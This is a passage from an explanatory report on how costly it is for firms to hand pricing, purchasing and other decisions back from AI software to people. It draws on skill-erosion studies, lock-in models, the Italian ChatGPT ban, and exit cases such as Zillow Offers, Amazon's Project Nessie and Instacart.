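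A firm that still employs a skilled buyer has less to lose by returning the work to her, but it may also get more from software, because she might write the best instructions for it. *Agentic Interactions* compared people negotiating with each other to agents following people's written instructions. Results varied at least as much among the agents as among the people, and depended heavily on who had written the agents' instructions.

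### How often agents buy without approval

Automated bidding for advertisements is routine, but few firms let newer AI agents place other orders on their own. In July, PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported a survey in which every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms restricted AI agents to looking up information, such as a supplier's price, and didn't let them place orders. In November, *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (2026), from the Russian trade site Sostav, reported a similar figure for decisions of all kinds, with only 10% of companies letting AI agents decide without a person.

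These surveys probably miss older reordering programs, which buy more stock whenever it falls below a set level, because few managers would call them AI agents. The surveys may also be going out of date. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) described agents that were already negotiating terms and closing deals at scale. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's New AI Agent Purchases Business Supplies* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic introduced an app in which Claude buys supplies for small businesses. No reliable figure exists for the share of business orders that agents place without approval.

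As of late 2026, rivals had not yet delegated most purchasing decisions to AI agents. A shop that gave up its buying agent would mostly compete with shops where people still approved the orders, so its competitive disadvantage should be small for now.

Nobody has directly measured the penalty for withdrawing, and no published study compares what a firm paid before and after it returned its buying from software to people. A large retailer could test this without withdrawing completely by randomly assigning 1,000 small suppliers to its software or to human buyers, then comparing prices, late deliveries and staff costs after one round of contract renewals. The test would measure the cost to a retailer that withdraws alone, but not how much of that cost comes from its rivals.

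## Testing whether people could take the work back

A retailer can compare its software with human buyers only if it still has buyers who know how to negotiate. Estimates of the cost of taking decisions back from AI assume that somebody can do the work. If nobody can, the firm must first pay to hire and train people, and this transition cost tends to grow the longer the software runs.

### Why going back gets harder with time

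Suppose the kettle shop had ten people setting prices when it bought its program, and 15% of those who remain leave each year. Nobody replaces them, because there is no pricing job to fill. After five years, four or five are left, and after ten years, two are left.

The shop's records change as well. The program may keep only a score for each product, which it recalculates every night, rather than the past prices and sales that a clerk would need. The vendor may also store the sales history in a format that staff can't read.

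Meanwhile the shop may add products and price changes that clerks have never handled. The number of clerks it would need to take over these decisions is the number made each day, times the minutes each one takes, divided by the minutes a clerk works in a day. If the shop sells 2,000 products and the program changes each price three times a day, it makes 6,000 decisions a day. At two minutes each, these would take 200 hours, or about 29 clerks working seven hours a day. At £30,000 each, the clerks would cost about £870,000 a year, more than the shop's £500,000 profit. If the number of decisions grew by 30% a year, the shop would need over 100 clerks within five years.

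But if clerks reviewed each product once a week, they would make only 400 decisions a day, and two clerks could manage that for £60,000 a year. An assessor should therefore ask how many of the program's decisions were worth making before concluding that people couldn't do the work.

### Measured loss of skill

The closest commercial case is a firm that Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). Its software had automated fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings and machines. Managers discontinued the software, although it seemed to work well. The accountants then struggled to do the job by hand, which disrupted clients' business, according to UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024). Rinta-Kahila and colleagues concluded that staff had become complacent and that neither workers nor managers may notice the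 loss of skill while the software is running. The accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial, Rinta-Kahila reported in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024). The case covers a single firm, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Experiments can measure the effect more precisely, though over minutes instead of years. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes randomised trials with 1,222 people. In one trial, participants solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then three more without help. Those who had been given GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone.

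That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. When a second trial screened everyone beforehand, the gap shrank, with people who had been given the AI solving 71% of problems and those who never had it solving 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who never had the AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them.

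In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) also found that people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. Predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do alone. So an assessor can't judge how well a pricing team would do without its software from the results it gets with it.

The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from four Polish medical centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. Scientific American reports that doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The medical news site HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. Every doctor had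 done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

Other researchers dispute that these doctors lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial found that the same class of AI didn't improve detection, so it is less clear that doctors came to depend on it.

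### How far medicine and aviation apply to a shop

These results make it plausible that unpractised skills fade, but an assessor couldn't apply their figures to pricing or purchasing. A doctor has to spot a growth during the procedure, whereas a pricing clerk can take an hour, look up last year's sales and correct a bad price the next morning. But much of the clerk's knowledge is about particular customers and rivals, and it goes out of date even if her general ability doesn't fade.

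An airline pilot may have to take over from the autopilot within seconds, so airlines make pilots practise in simulators, whereas the kettle shop's owner can choose a quiet week in February to start pricing by hand. But a flight simulator can reproduce an engine failure quite well, and no shop has a simulator that reproduces how its competitors behave.

A firm can slow the loss of skill by paying to keep people in practice. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose software usually does a task better than its workers but sometimes fails. Involving the workers lowers output today but preserves their skill for days when the software is down. Suppose a practised clerk would save the kettle shop £1,000 on each such day. If the software fails on 5% of 250 working days, her skill is worth £12,500 a year. If the vendor cuts failures to 1%, her skill is worth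 only £2,500 a year, and the owner has much less reason to pay for practice.

The clerk can also take her skill to a rival, although Singh and colleagues show that firms may offer practice to attract good workers who want to keep learning. Their suggestions include requiring staff to handle some cases without AI or to record their own judgement before seeing the software's. A firm that wants only a temporary fallback will probably keep fewer skilled people than one that wants the option of taking the work back permanently.

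### Lock-in when delegation gets worse

If software makes more mistakes and nobody catches them, one might expect firms to go back to people. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that they might not. The argument adapts a theory by the economist Brian Arthur, who explained how people can get stuck with an inferior technology because it becomes more useful as others adopt it. In Hila's version, the value of delegating to one user is

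*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*.

Here *n* is the number of users who delegate, *P* is the quality of the results and *C* is the effort needed to get them. In the last term, which comes from Arthur, each user gains *r* for every other user who works the same way, perhaps because they can share data formats and trained staff. Hila changes Arthur's model by letting quality depend on *n*. Quality may rise at first, but beyond some threshold it falls, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

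Hila writes the equation only for delegation, but the same form can describe checking every decision by hand. The table uses invented figures for 100 shops, with *r* set at 0.2.

| Method | When 50 shops delegate | When 90 shops delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating | 80/4 + 10 = 30 | 60/4 + 18 = 33 |
| Checking by hand | 90/6 + 10 = 25 | 72/6 + 2 = 14 |

The quality of delegated work falls from 80 to 60, but the advantage of delegating grows from 5 to 19, because hand-checking has also got worse as skills faded and few shops are left to share its costs. A shop that noticed the errors would still lose by returning to hand-checking on its own.

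Hila calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each user does better by delegating, no matter what the others do. That holds only if *r* is small. In the example, all 100 shops would score 35 if they all checked by hand, and none would then gain by being the only one to delegate. The shops could therefore keep an agreement to check by hand without anyone policing it.

The paper presents no data. In kettle pricing, *r* may be close to zero because a shop gains little when its rival buys the same program, so any lock-in would have to come from competition for customers. Hila expects the lock-in to be temporary if undetected errors multiply until nobody can tell good work from bad.

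### Why managers might leave profitable software alone

Even a manager who could step in at any time may not want to. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in the journal Strategy Science, models a market in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model from an enormous list. The agent predicts how each option would turn out, picks the one that looks best and corrects its predictions when the results come in, but it gets results only for the options it tries.

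The paper proves that such a market eventually settles into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and chooses the best option according to its predictions. An agent can still be wrong about options it has never tried.

In the paper's example, two firms make a product that costs 10 a unit, and the price is 100 minus their combined output. Each firm's agent can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. Its starting beliefs lead it to expect profits of 837, 778 and 534 respectively, so both agents choose 22.5. The price is then 55, and each firm earns about 1,013, ignoring random noise in prices. This is more than either agent expected from any option, so neither tries 30, which would earn 1,125 if the other firm stayed at 22.5. If both produced 30, each would earn only 900. Because neither agent discovers that it could earn more by producing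 30, profits stay high and customers pay more.

A manager can disturb this by searching for a new business model and adding it to the agent's list. According to the paper, she will do so only if

ηδ*ᵈ*(2ω − 1)*s*/(1 − δ) > *K* + φ + η(1 − δ*ᵈ*)*V*.

The left side is the expected gain. The search succeeds with probability η and saves *s* a year, starting after *d* years of disruption. A pound next year is worth δ pounds today. With probability ω, the market returns to its high profits and the firm keeps the saving. Otherwise competition breaks out. On the right side, *K* is the cost of the search, φ covers retaliation and poor results during the disruption, and *V* is the present value of leaving everything alone.

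Suppose the kettle shop's owner has an even chance of finding a way to save £200,000 a year, after two years of disruption. Let δ be 0.9, ω be 0.75, and *K* and φ total £100,000. The left side is £405,000. If the shop now earns £300,000 a year, *V* is £3 million and the right side is £385,000, so she searches. If it earns £500,000 a year, the right side is £575,000, so she leaves the software alone. She is equally able to intervene in both cases, but the higher profits remove her motive to do so.

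The formula probably understates her reluctance because it deducts only an amount equal to the saving, while according to the paper, profits would approach zero if competition broke out. The model is also untested, and adding an option to an agent's list is a smaller change than returning decisions to people.

### A paper exit plan

Writing an exit plan is the easiest way to test whether people could take over. The plan lists the people who would make the decisions, the data they would need, and the time and money the change would take. If the kettle shop's owner can't fill in the names, she has learned in an afternoon that she has no one lined up to make the decisions.

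Financial regulators already require plans of this kind. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support their critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave a vendor without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another vendor or bring them in-house.

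The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, expects them to have an exit plan for each material outsourcing arrangement. The plan should cover both an orderly exit and a "stressed" one, for example after the vendor becomes insolvent.

Both sets of rules deal with dependence on a vendor rather than dependence on software. A bank could comply by moving to another vendor's pricing program or running one itself, without employing anyone who can set a price. A plan can also name people who can no longer do the work. The accounting firm's managers could have written such a plan, because they hadn't noticed that their staff's skills had faded.

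### A holdout of products that people price

A holdout is a random share of decisions that people keep making while software makes the rest. The kettle shop might draw 200 of its 2,000 products at random and have a clerk price them for six months. Comparing profits on the two groups would estimate the cost of giving up the software while rivals keep theirs. The clerk would also stay in practice, and the shop would learn about prices its program never tries.

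The sample has to be large enough. If the average product earns £125 in six months, with a standard deviation of £100, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about £15, or 12%. The test would probably reveal a 20% loss but could easily miss a 5% loss, which would cost the shop £25,000 a year.

A holdout, in which people price some of a shop's products and a program prices the rest, can make people look better than they would be after a full withdrawal. The owner may give the job to her best clerk, who has ten times as long for each product as she would if she priced the whole range. The clerk may also copy the program's prices for similar items. Another problem is that products can affect one another's sales. If the clerk prices one kettle too high, shoppers may buy another that the program priced, and that sale would count in the program's favor. Randomly choosing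 whole categories, such as all kettles or all toasters, would reduce this second problem but leave fewer units to compare.

Rivals may also ignore a change to a tenth of the shop's range and respond to a change in all of it.

### A timed drill

In a drill, the firm switches the software off entirely and staff do the work themselves. Unlike a holdout, this tests whether they can handle the full volume. The assessor would record how long staff took to set the first price, how many decisions and mistakes they made each day, and which data they couldn't find.

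A one-day drill can be too easy. Staff can leave most prices where the program last set them, postpone difficult decisions and work late, but they couldn't keep this up for a year. Rivals may also not have reacted by the time the program comes back on. The fast retailers in Brown and MacKay's data took two or three days to respond fully to a slow rival's price change. A drill at a similar shop should therefore last at least a week, and longer if rivals need time to win over its regular customers.

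An airline that ran its drill on half-empty flights in February would learn little about how its staff would cope with full flights in August. A surprise drill gives a better idea of what would happen if the vendor failed, because staff who know the date can prepare spreadsheets in advance. Some preparation is realistic, though, if the withdrawal is planned. A short drill can also underestimate people, who might improve a great deal in their second month.

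### Outages and Italy's ban on ChatGPT

An unplanned outage tests whether people can do the work without the software. Its cost can still be a misleading guide to the cost of taking the work back permanently, because staff expect the software to return and may wait for it. If rivals use the same vendor, they lose their software too, so the outage resembles firms giving up the software together. The closure of the New York Stock Exchange's floor provided similar evidence about the effects of removing people.

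Italy's ban on ChatGPT was a longer interruption that affected a whole country. The data protection authority imposed it on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. Researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who still had access.

*Beyond Code* (2025) used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to follow about 88,000 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. It matched Italians with similar users in the other two countries. Italians' output, measured by new projects and changes to code, fell by 6.4% relative to the others during the ban and then returned to its earlier level. The drop was largest in the first and last weeks of the ban, which gives no clear sign that people steadily adapted.

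Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied over 36,000 GitHub users for only the first four working days. They found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced programmers were more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems. An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that output fell by about half for two working days before recovering.

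The two later results can both be right, because they cover different periods and measure output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have slowed beginners down with its mistakes or distracted them. The pair also found a jump in Italians' interest in tools that could get around the ban, so the effect of losing access could be larger than measured.

The ban is weak evidence of what would happen at a firm that has delegated work to AI for ten years. ChatGPT had existed for only four months at the time, so few programmers had lost skills or left because of it. Programmers also used it mainly for help and decided for themselves what to do with its answers. In 2026, according to Singh and colleagues, AI generates about three quarters of new code at Google. A four-week ban there would probably be far more disruptive.

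The cost appears much larger when measured by share prices. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by about 9% during the ban. A slightly later draft reported a greater effect for smaller firms.

Four weeks of lost profit can't explain a 9% gap. If a firm is worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by less than 0.6%. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules later, or the exposed firms may have fallen behind for other reasons. The 9% is therefore a poor estimate of what working without ChatGPT cost these firms.

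Financial analysts are a closer comparison to unilateral withdrawal, because Italian analysts lost the tool while foreign analysts covering the same companies kept it. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that the Italian analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts. This result is about the analysts' output, but their employers' profits may have changed much less in a month.

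## Interpreting the cases of firms that gave up algorithmic decisions

Italy's programmers lost ChatGPT because a regulator stepped in, but some firms have given up software by choice. Amazon shelved a program that set some of its prices, the property site Zillow stopped buying homes based on its own price forecasts, and the grocery delivery company Instacart stopped letting retailers show different shoppers different prices for the same item. All three companies are still in business, but the owner of the kettle shop can't assume she would do as well with her spreadsheet. A firm can drop software because it doesn't work, and it can switch to other software or not replace it at all.

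### Questions to ask about an exit

An assessor would want to compare what the software was earning when the firm dropped it with what people would have earned at the same task, because a program can lose money in a bad year and still lose less than a clerk would have. If the kettle shop's program chose such bad prices that it cost the shop £50,000 a year, the owner would gain by switching it off, whatever her rivals did.

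It also matters whether rivals kept their software. If every firm in the trade dropped its software in the same month, their accounts would show only the benefit they gave up, with no added loss from competing against firms that still used it. News reports about one firm's decision often leave out what its competitors did, so an assessor may have to look that up separately.

A firm that drops its software may give the decision to its staff, buy a different program, or leave the business. Only giving the decision to staff counts as withdrawal. If a shop stopped selling kettles, nobody would need to price them, so its survival would show only that it could stay in business without selling them.

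The assessor would then follow the firm's profit and market share for a year or two. The assessor needs both because a firm can lose customers and still earn more, as the Australian petrol retailer did. Comparing the firm with its own past can mislead. If the kettle shop's profit rose by 4% after the owner went back to her spreadsheet while other shops' profits rose by 10%, the change may have cost her money without her noticing.

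### Why the exits on record look cheap

Suppose ten shops use pricing software. Giving it up alone would cost the first shop £10,000 a year, the second £20,000, and so on up to £100,000 for the tenth. Each owner would pay up to £35,000 a year to set her own prices again, so only the three shops with the lowest costs give up the software. An assessor who studied only those three would estimate the average cost at £20,000, little more than a third of the true average of £55,000.

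Including firms whose software failed makes the estimate worse. If we add two shops whose programs set such bad prices that withdrawing would save one £20,000 a year and the other £40,000, both will withdraw. The average cost for the five exits is then zero, while the average for all twelve shops is about £41,000. Anyone who looked only at the exits would conclude that taking pricing back costs firms nothing.

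Outside pressure reduces this problem. Suppose customers threaten a boycott that would cost each of the original ten shops £40,000 a year if it kept its software. The owners would now give up software that had been worth up to £75,000 a year to them, so seven of the ten would withdraw. The average value of the software given up would rise from £20,000 to £40,000 a year. Firms that retreat under public pressure should therefore include some whose software worked well. An order that firms can't refuse, such as the Italian ban, reduces the problem further because it also reaches firms with high withdrawal costs.

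Some exits also get more publicity than others. A listed company that writes off $300 million has to tell its investors, but a shop that lets its clerk set prices again is unlikely to announce it. The unpublicized exits could be cheaper or more expensive than the well-known ones.

### Zillow stops buying homes

Zillow runs a website that lists homes for sale, and it earns most of its money from estate agents who advertise there. In 2018 it began buying homes through a service called Zillow Offers. It forecast what a home would sell for some months later, made the owner a cash offer, renovated the home and resold it. Its main rivals in this business, known as iBuying, were Opendoor and Offerpad.

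In October 2021 Zillow stopped signing contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year. It blamed a backlog of renovations and a lack of capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying service for good, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said instead that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* explains that Zillow had found it too hard to forecast prices six months ahead and thought the business would need too much capital.

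Zillow bought 9,680 homes between July and September and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. In its results for that quarter, Zillow (2021) cut the value of its unsold homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. The cut equaled about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought. It was still bound by the contracts it had signed before deciding to stop, as the kettle shop was by the orders it had accepted.

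Zillow's home-trading service was losing money when the company dropped it. The division that traded homes lost $422 million before tax in that quarter. It had also lost $254 million in the first nine months of 2020, before the forecasts went so badly wrong. Zillow could expect to earn more without the service, so the cost of withdrawing was negative.

None of this shows that people would have forecast better. House prices had risen very fast during the pandemic, and experienced human buyers might have overpaid too. Slow renovations caused some of the trouble, and they would have delayed sales whoever had set the prices.

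Zillow left the business of trading homes instead of handing the decision to people. It planned to cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 jobs and to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion. It could afford to leave because its advertising business made a $130 million profit in the same quarter, and it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. A company that only traded homes could not have left as easily.

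Zillow's revenue in 2024 was about $2.2 billion, close to what its remaining businesses brought in when it closed its home-buying service, and it made a small profit in 2025. In 2022 it agreed to refer sellers who wanted a cash offer to Opendoor, so some of its visitors still got a price from an iBuyer's software, but Zillow no longer had to buy the homes.

Opendoor and Offerpad kept buying homes, and they have not prospered. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022 as the US housing market weakened. In the third quarter of 2025 it bought only 1,169 homes, a third as many as a year earlier, and lost $90 million, according to Opendoor's *Q3 2025 Open House*. It then expanded again, buying 4,378 homes in the second quarter of 2026. Compared with the same quarter of 2025, it bought about two and a half times as many homes but sold barely half as many, and its loss grew from $29 million to $162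 million.

Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026) repeated its managers' plan to break even by the end of 2026, on an adjusted measure of profit that looks twelve months ahead. Investors seemed unconvinced in November, when the shares fell 13% to $1.56 the day after the company filed its third-quarter results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies (OPEN) Drops 13% After Q3 2026 Earnings Filing* (2026). Offerpad's revenue fell from about $4 billion in 2022 to less than $1 billion in 2024, and it lost money in both years.

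Zillow's rivals therefore kept their software and gained Zillow's customers, but they couldn't profit from this. Zillow resembles the two shops whose programs chose bad prices. Its exit is good evidence that a large company can abandon an algorithm that loses money, but few people would doubt that.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, partly over a pricing program that Amazon code-named Project Nessie. The version of the complaint filed that November (FTC, 2023) alleges that Nessie predicted whether the online shops with the lowest price for a product would copy a price rise by Amazon. Amazon allegedly raised its price where a rise looked likely to succeed, and kept the higher price if the other shops followed.

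Suppose Amazon and the kettle shop both sell a kettle for £30, and the shop's program copies Amazon's price. Amazon could raise its price to £33, wait for the program to follow, and lose few customers to the shop. Until the program followed, though, shoppers could still buy the kettle from the shop for £30. The FTC alleges that Amazon thought this risk worth taking if other shops followed at least 20% of the time. If that was the break-even point, each success had to cover the losses from four failures, so a price rise that earned an extra £400 when others followed could lose up to £100 when they didn't.

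According to the FTC, Amazon calculated that Nessie earned it $334 million of extra profit in 2018 and more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018, even though the higher prices reduced the number of items it sold. Amazon's operating profit in 2018 was about $12.4 billion, so Nessie would have supplied less than 3% of it. Giving up that much would be costly but far from ruinous.

Amazon disputes that the program was a success. Tim Doyle, a spokesman, told Fortune (2023) that Nessie was an old algorithm that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes". In Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*, he said Amazon had used it to stop its price matching from pushing some prices unsustainably low. He said Amazon ran it on a subset of products for a few years, but scrapped it because it "didn't work as intended".

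How to classify the case depends on which account is right. If the FTC is right, regulatory scrutiny led Amazon to stop a program that earned it hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but if Amazon is right, Nessie was another failed program. Both accounts could be partly true, since a program can raise profits and still fail to do what its owner built it to do.

The FTC alleges that Amazon switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, usually pausing it during the holiday season and Prime Day, when journalists and shoppers watched prices more closely. By the FTC's account, Amazon last paused the program in 2019, under regulatory scrutiny. In January 2022 a senior executive raised the idea of reviving it, possibly with a different way of choosing its targets. The FTC says no technical barrier would prevent that.

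If this is accurate, Amazon's transition cost was close to zero in both directions. But short pauses can make a permanent exit look cheaper than it is, because a firm that resumes can recover the profit it missed. Amazon allegedly tried to do this in January 2017 by running Nessie on twice as many products as before the holidays.

Other shops' price-matching programs presumably carried on after 2019, but they gave their owners no special advantage over Amazon once Nessie had stopped, because a program that copied Amazon's price increases would also copy its price cuts. Amazon used Nessie to make money from rivals' software, whereas the argument from competition concerns firms that need software to defend themselves against their rivals' software.

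When Amazon switched Nessie off, another algorithm, not staff, presumably took over pricing these products. The FTC describes Nessie as a departure from Amazon's normal strategy, in which that other algorithm responds to competitors' prices. Giving up an algorithm in this way can reduce a company's profit without returning any decision to a person.

No court has yet decided which account of Nessie is right. In 2024 Judge John Chun let the FTC's case against Amazon proceed but dismissed a few of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their claims about Nessie in March 2025, according to Law360. The FTC's complaint includes a separate claim that Nessie was an unfair method of competition.

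MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025) gives the trial date as 29 March 2027. In autumn 2026 the two sides argued over whether to keep that date, because delays to a separate trial in California might push back the others (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). On 25 November they answered each other's last major pretrial requests, according to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*. Replies are due on 23 December, and Chun will decide the case without a jury.

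Rhodes also reports the plaintiffs' estimate that Amazon's pricing rules cost US consumers more than $11 billion a year. That figure covers all the rules, including penalties for sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, so it isn't a sound basis for estimating what Amazon lost by stopping Nessie.

### Instacart and Wendy's

Instacart delivers groceries from other companies' shops. Some of those companies used Instacart's Eversight software to test what customers would pay, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Two people ordering the same item from the same shop at the same time could see different prices. A study by Consumer Reports and two other nonprofits found that some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others. Reuters' *Instacart Ends AI-Based Variable Pricing After Consumer Ire* (2025) reports that the FTC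 had questioned the company about the tool. Consumer Reports also mentions a proposed federal law that would ban some kinds of individualised pricing.

On 22 December 2025, Instacart ended the tests with immediate effect. It said they had involved only a small number of retailers and had never used personal data or responded to supply and demand, but admitted that they had "missed the mark for some customers". Retailers would go on setting their own prices and could still charge different prices in different stores.

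The retailers lost a way to run experiments, but people may not have taken over any pricing decisions. A grocer can still learn how prices affect sales, though less precisely. It might once have shown a jar of coffee at $8 to half of one store's customers and $9 to the other half. Now it can charge $8 in one store and $9 in another, but if the second store sells fewer jars, that may be because its customers drink less coffee anyway. The grocer would later set slightly worse prices as a result, and might never trace the loss to the end of the tests.

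Instacart has done well since. Its revenue rose 14% and its net income 36% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Retail TouchPoints' *CEO Chris Rogers Shares AI and Ad Strategy*. Instacart (2026) reported another 14% rise in revenue for the second quarter. These figures can't show that ending the tests cost Instacart nothing, because the tests involved so few retailers that even a large effect on them would barely have changed the company's totals.

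Retail TouchPoints also reports that retailers that charge the same prices on Instacart as in their stores grow 10% faster there than those that add a markup. Customers may be rewarding the matching prices, or those retailers may have been more popular to begin with. If customers are rewarding simple prices, a grocer that gives up elaborate pricing might gain sales from rivals that keep it, in which case the competitive cost of giving it up would be negative.

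Other companies have not followed Instacart. The Associated Press' *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (October 2026) described shoppers as angry and confused about the pricing technology that restaurant chains and major retailers were adopting. Rivals that adopt unpopular software risk angering their own customers, so a firm under customer pressure may lose less by withdrawing alone than its managers fear.

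The American burger chain Wendy's retreated from a pricing plan before putting it into effect. In February 2024 its chief executive, Kirk Tanner, told investors that the company would begin testing dynamic pricing, which changes prices through the day, as early as 2025. After an outcry, the company said it had no plans to raise prices when its restaurants were busiest. Burger King mocked the idea with a free-burger promotion.

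Because Wendy's had never used the system, it had no profit from it to lose, no staff to retrain and no customers who had got used to it. The episode shows that public opinion can stop a firm from handing decisions to an algorithm, which may be much easier than getting the firm to take them back after ten years.

### Klarna's return to human customer service

Customer service is a useful comparison because firms can give part of it back to people and leave the rest with software. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting human agents so that customers could always speak to one.

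This was a partial withdrawal from software that probably did save money, though Siemiatkowski's remarks suggest that it also made service worse. If poor service drives customers away over the following year, the accounts will at first show only the lower wage bill. A manager who looked at them in the first month would therefore overestimate the cost of returning to human staff.

Klarna could divide its work between its assistant and people, which the kettle shop might find difficult. The assistant can answer a question about a payment date and pass a disputed refund to a person. The customer with the dispute will probably wait ten minutes for a good answer, but a shopper who sees a cheaper kettle elsewhere has no reason to wait. Klarna's experience therefore applies better to slow, complicated decisions, such as negotiating a large supply contract, than to repricing thousands of products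 a day.

### Surveys of abandoned AI projects

Surveys might seem to show that firms withdraw from AI far more often than these few well-known cases suggest. In 2025 S&P Global Market Intelligence, a research firm, found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects before they reached production, up from 17% a year earlier.

The words "before they reached production" rule that out. Most such projects are pilots, which a firm runs to decide whether to delegate. Suppose the kettle shop lets a program suggest prices for 20 products for a month, while a clerk still sets the real ones. If the owner then cancels the trial, her customers see the same prices as before and her rivals have nothing to exploit. She has lost the cost of the trial and perhaps a future gain, but she hasn't taken back a decision, because the clerk was setting the prices throughout.

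Abandoned pilots are also especially likely to involve software that failed, since firms run pilots partly to find out what doesn't work. A high rate of abandonment could equally mean that firms are testing carefully or that they are buying bad software. Either way, it doesn't show what a firm would lose by giving up a program that had set its prices successfully for years.

A different survey could help if it covered only abandoned systems that had made binding decisions for at least, say, a year. It would record how much of the firm's revenue depended on the system, who made the decisions after the firm abandoned it, and whether the firm's main competitors still used similar software. If 95 of every 100 abandoned projects were pilots, a survey of 1,000 abandoned projects would include only 50 exits worth studying, and many of those would be failures like Zillow's.

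### The cases compared

The table adds earlier cases: the brokers that suspended program trading, American's four fares of 1992, the advertising cuts at JPMorgan Chase and Procter & Gamble, and the firm whose accountants struggled after managers discontinued their software.

None of these firms handed decisions from a profitable system back to people while its rivals kept theirs. The brokers come closest on profit and competition, because index arbitrage made them money and some rivals continued it, but they stopped the activity instead of having people do it. If the FTC proves its figures, Nessie will also count as a profitable program that Amazon gave up while rivals kept theirs, but other software replaced it. People did take the work back at the accounting firm, but that case is evidence about lost skill, not about profit or rivals.

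If the argument from competition is right, firms will rarely take decisions back from algorithms, but they would also rarely do so if they were happy with their software.

| Case | Reason for exit | Who decided afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Bad forecasts, large losses and the need for capital | Nobody, because Zillow left the business | Zillow kept its profitable advertising business, while Opendoor was still losing money in 2026 |
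| Project Nessie, 2019 | Regulatory scrutiny, according to the FTC; poor results, according to Amazon | Amazon's other pricing software, presumably | Amazon gave up about $334 million a year if the FTC is right; trial due in March 2027 |
| Instacart's price tests, 2025 | Public criticism and questions from the FTC | Retailers, who already set the prices and may use software | Revenue grew 14% in both of the next two quarters; cost of stopping unknown |
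| Wendy's dynamic pricing, 2024 | Public criticism | The same people as before, because the tests never began | No withdrawal to measure |
| Klarna's customer service, 2025 | Lower quality of service | People for some enquiries and software for others | Klarna kept the assistant; cost of the extra staff unknown |
| Accounting firm's software | Managers discontinued it, although it seemed to work well | Accountants | Staff struggled, which disrupted clients' business |
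| Program trading, 1988–89 | Public criticism, then a client's boycott | Nobody, because the brokers stopped trading this way for themselves | Some brokers resumed within 18 months, then stopped again |
| American's four fares, 1992 | Rivals cut their prices | Software probably went on controlling the seats | American abandoned the simple fares within months |
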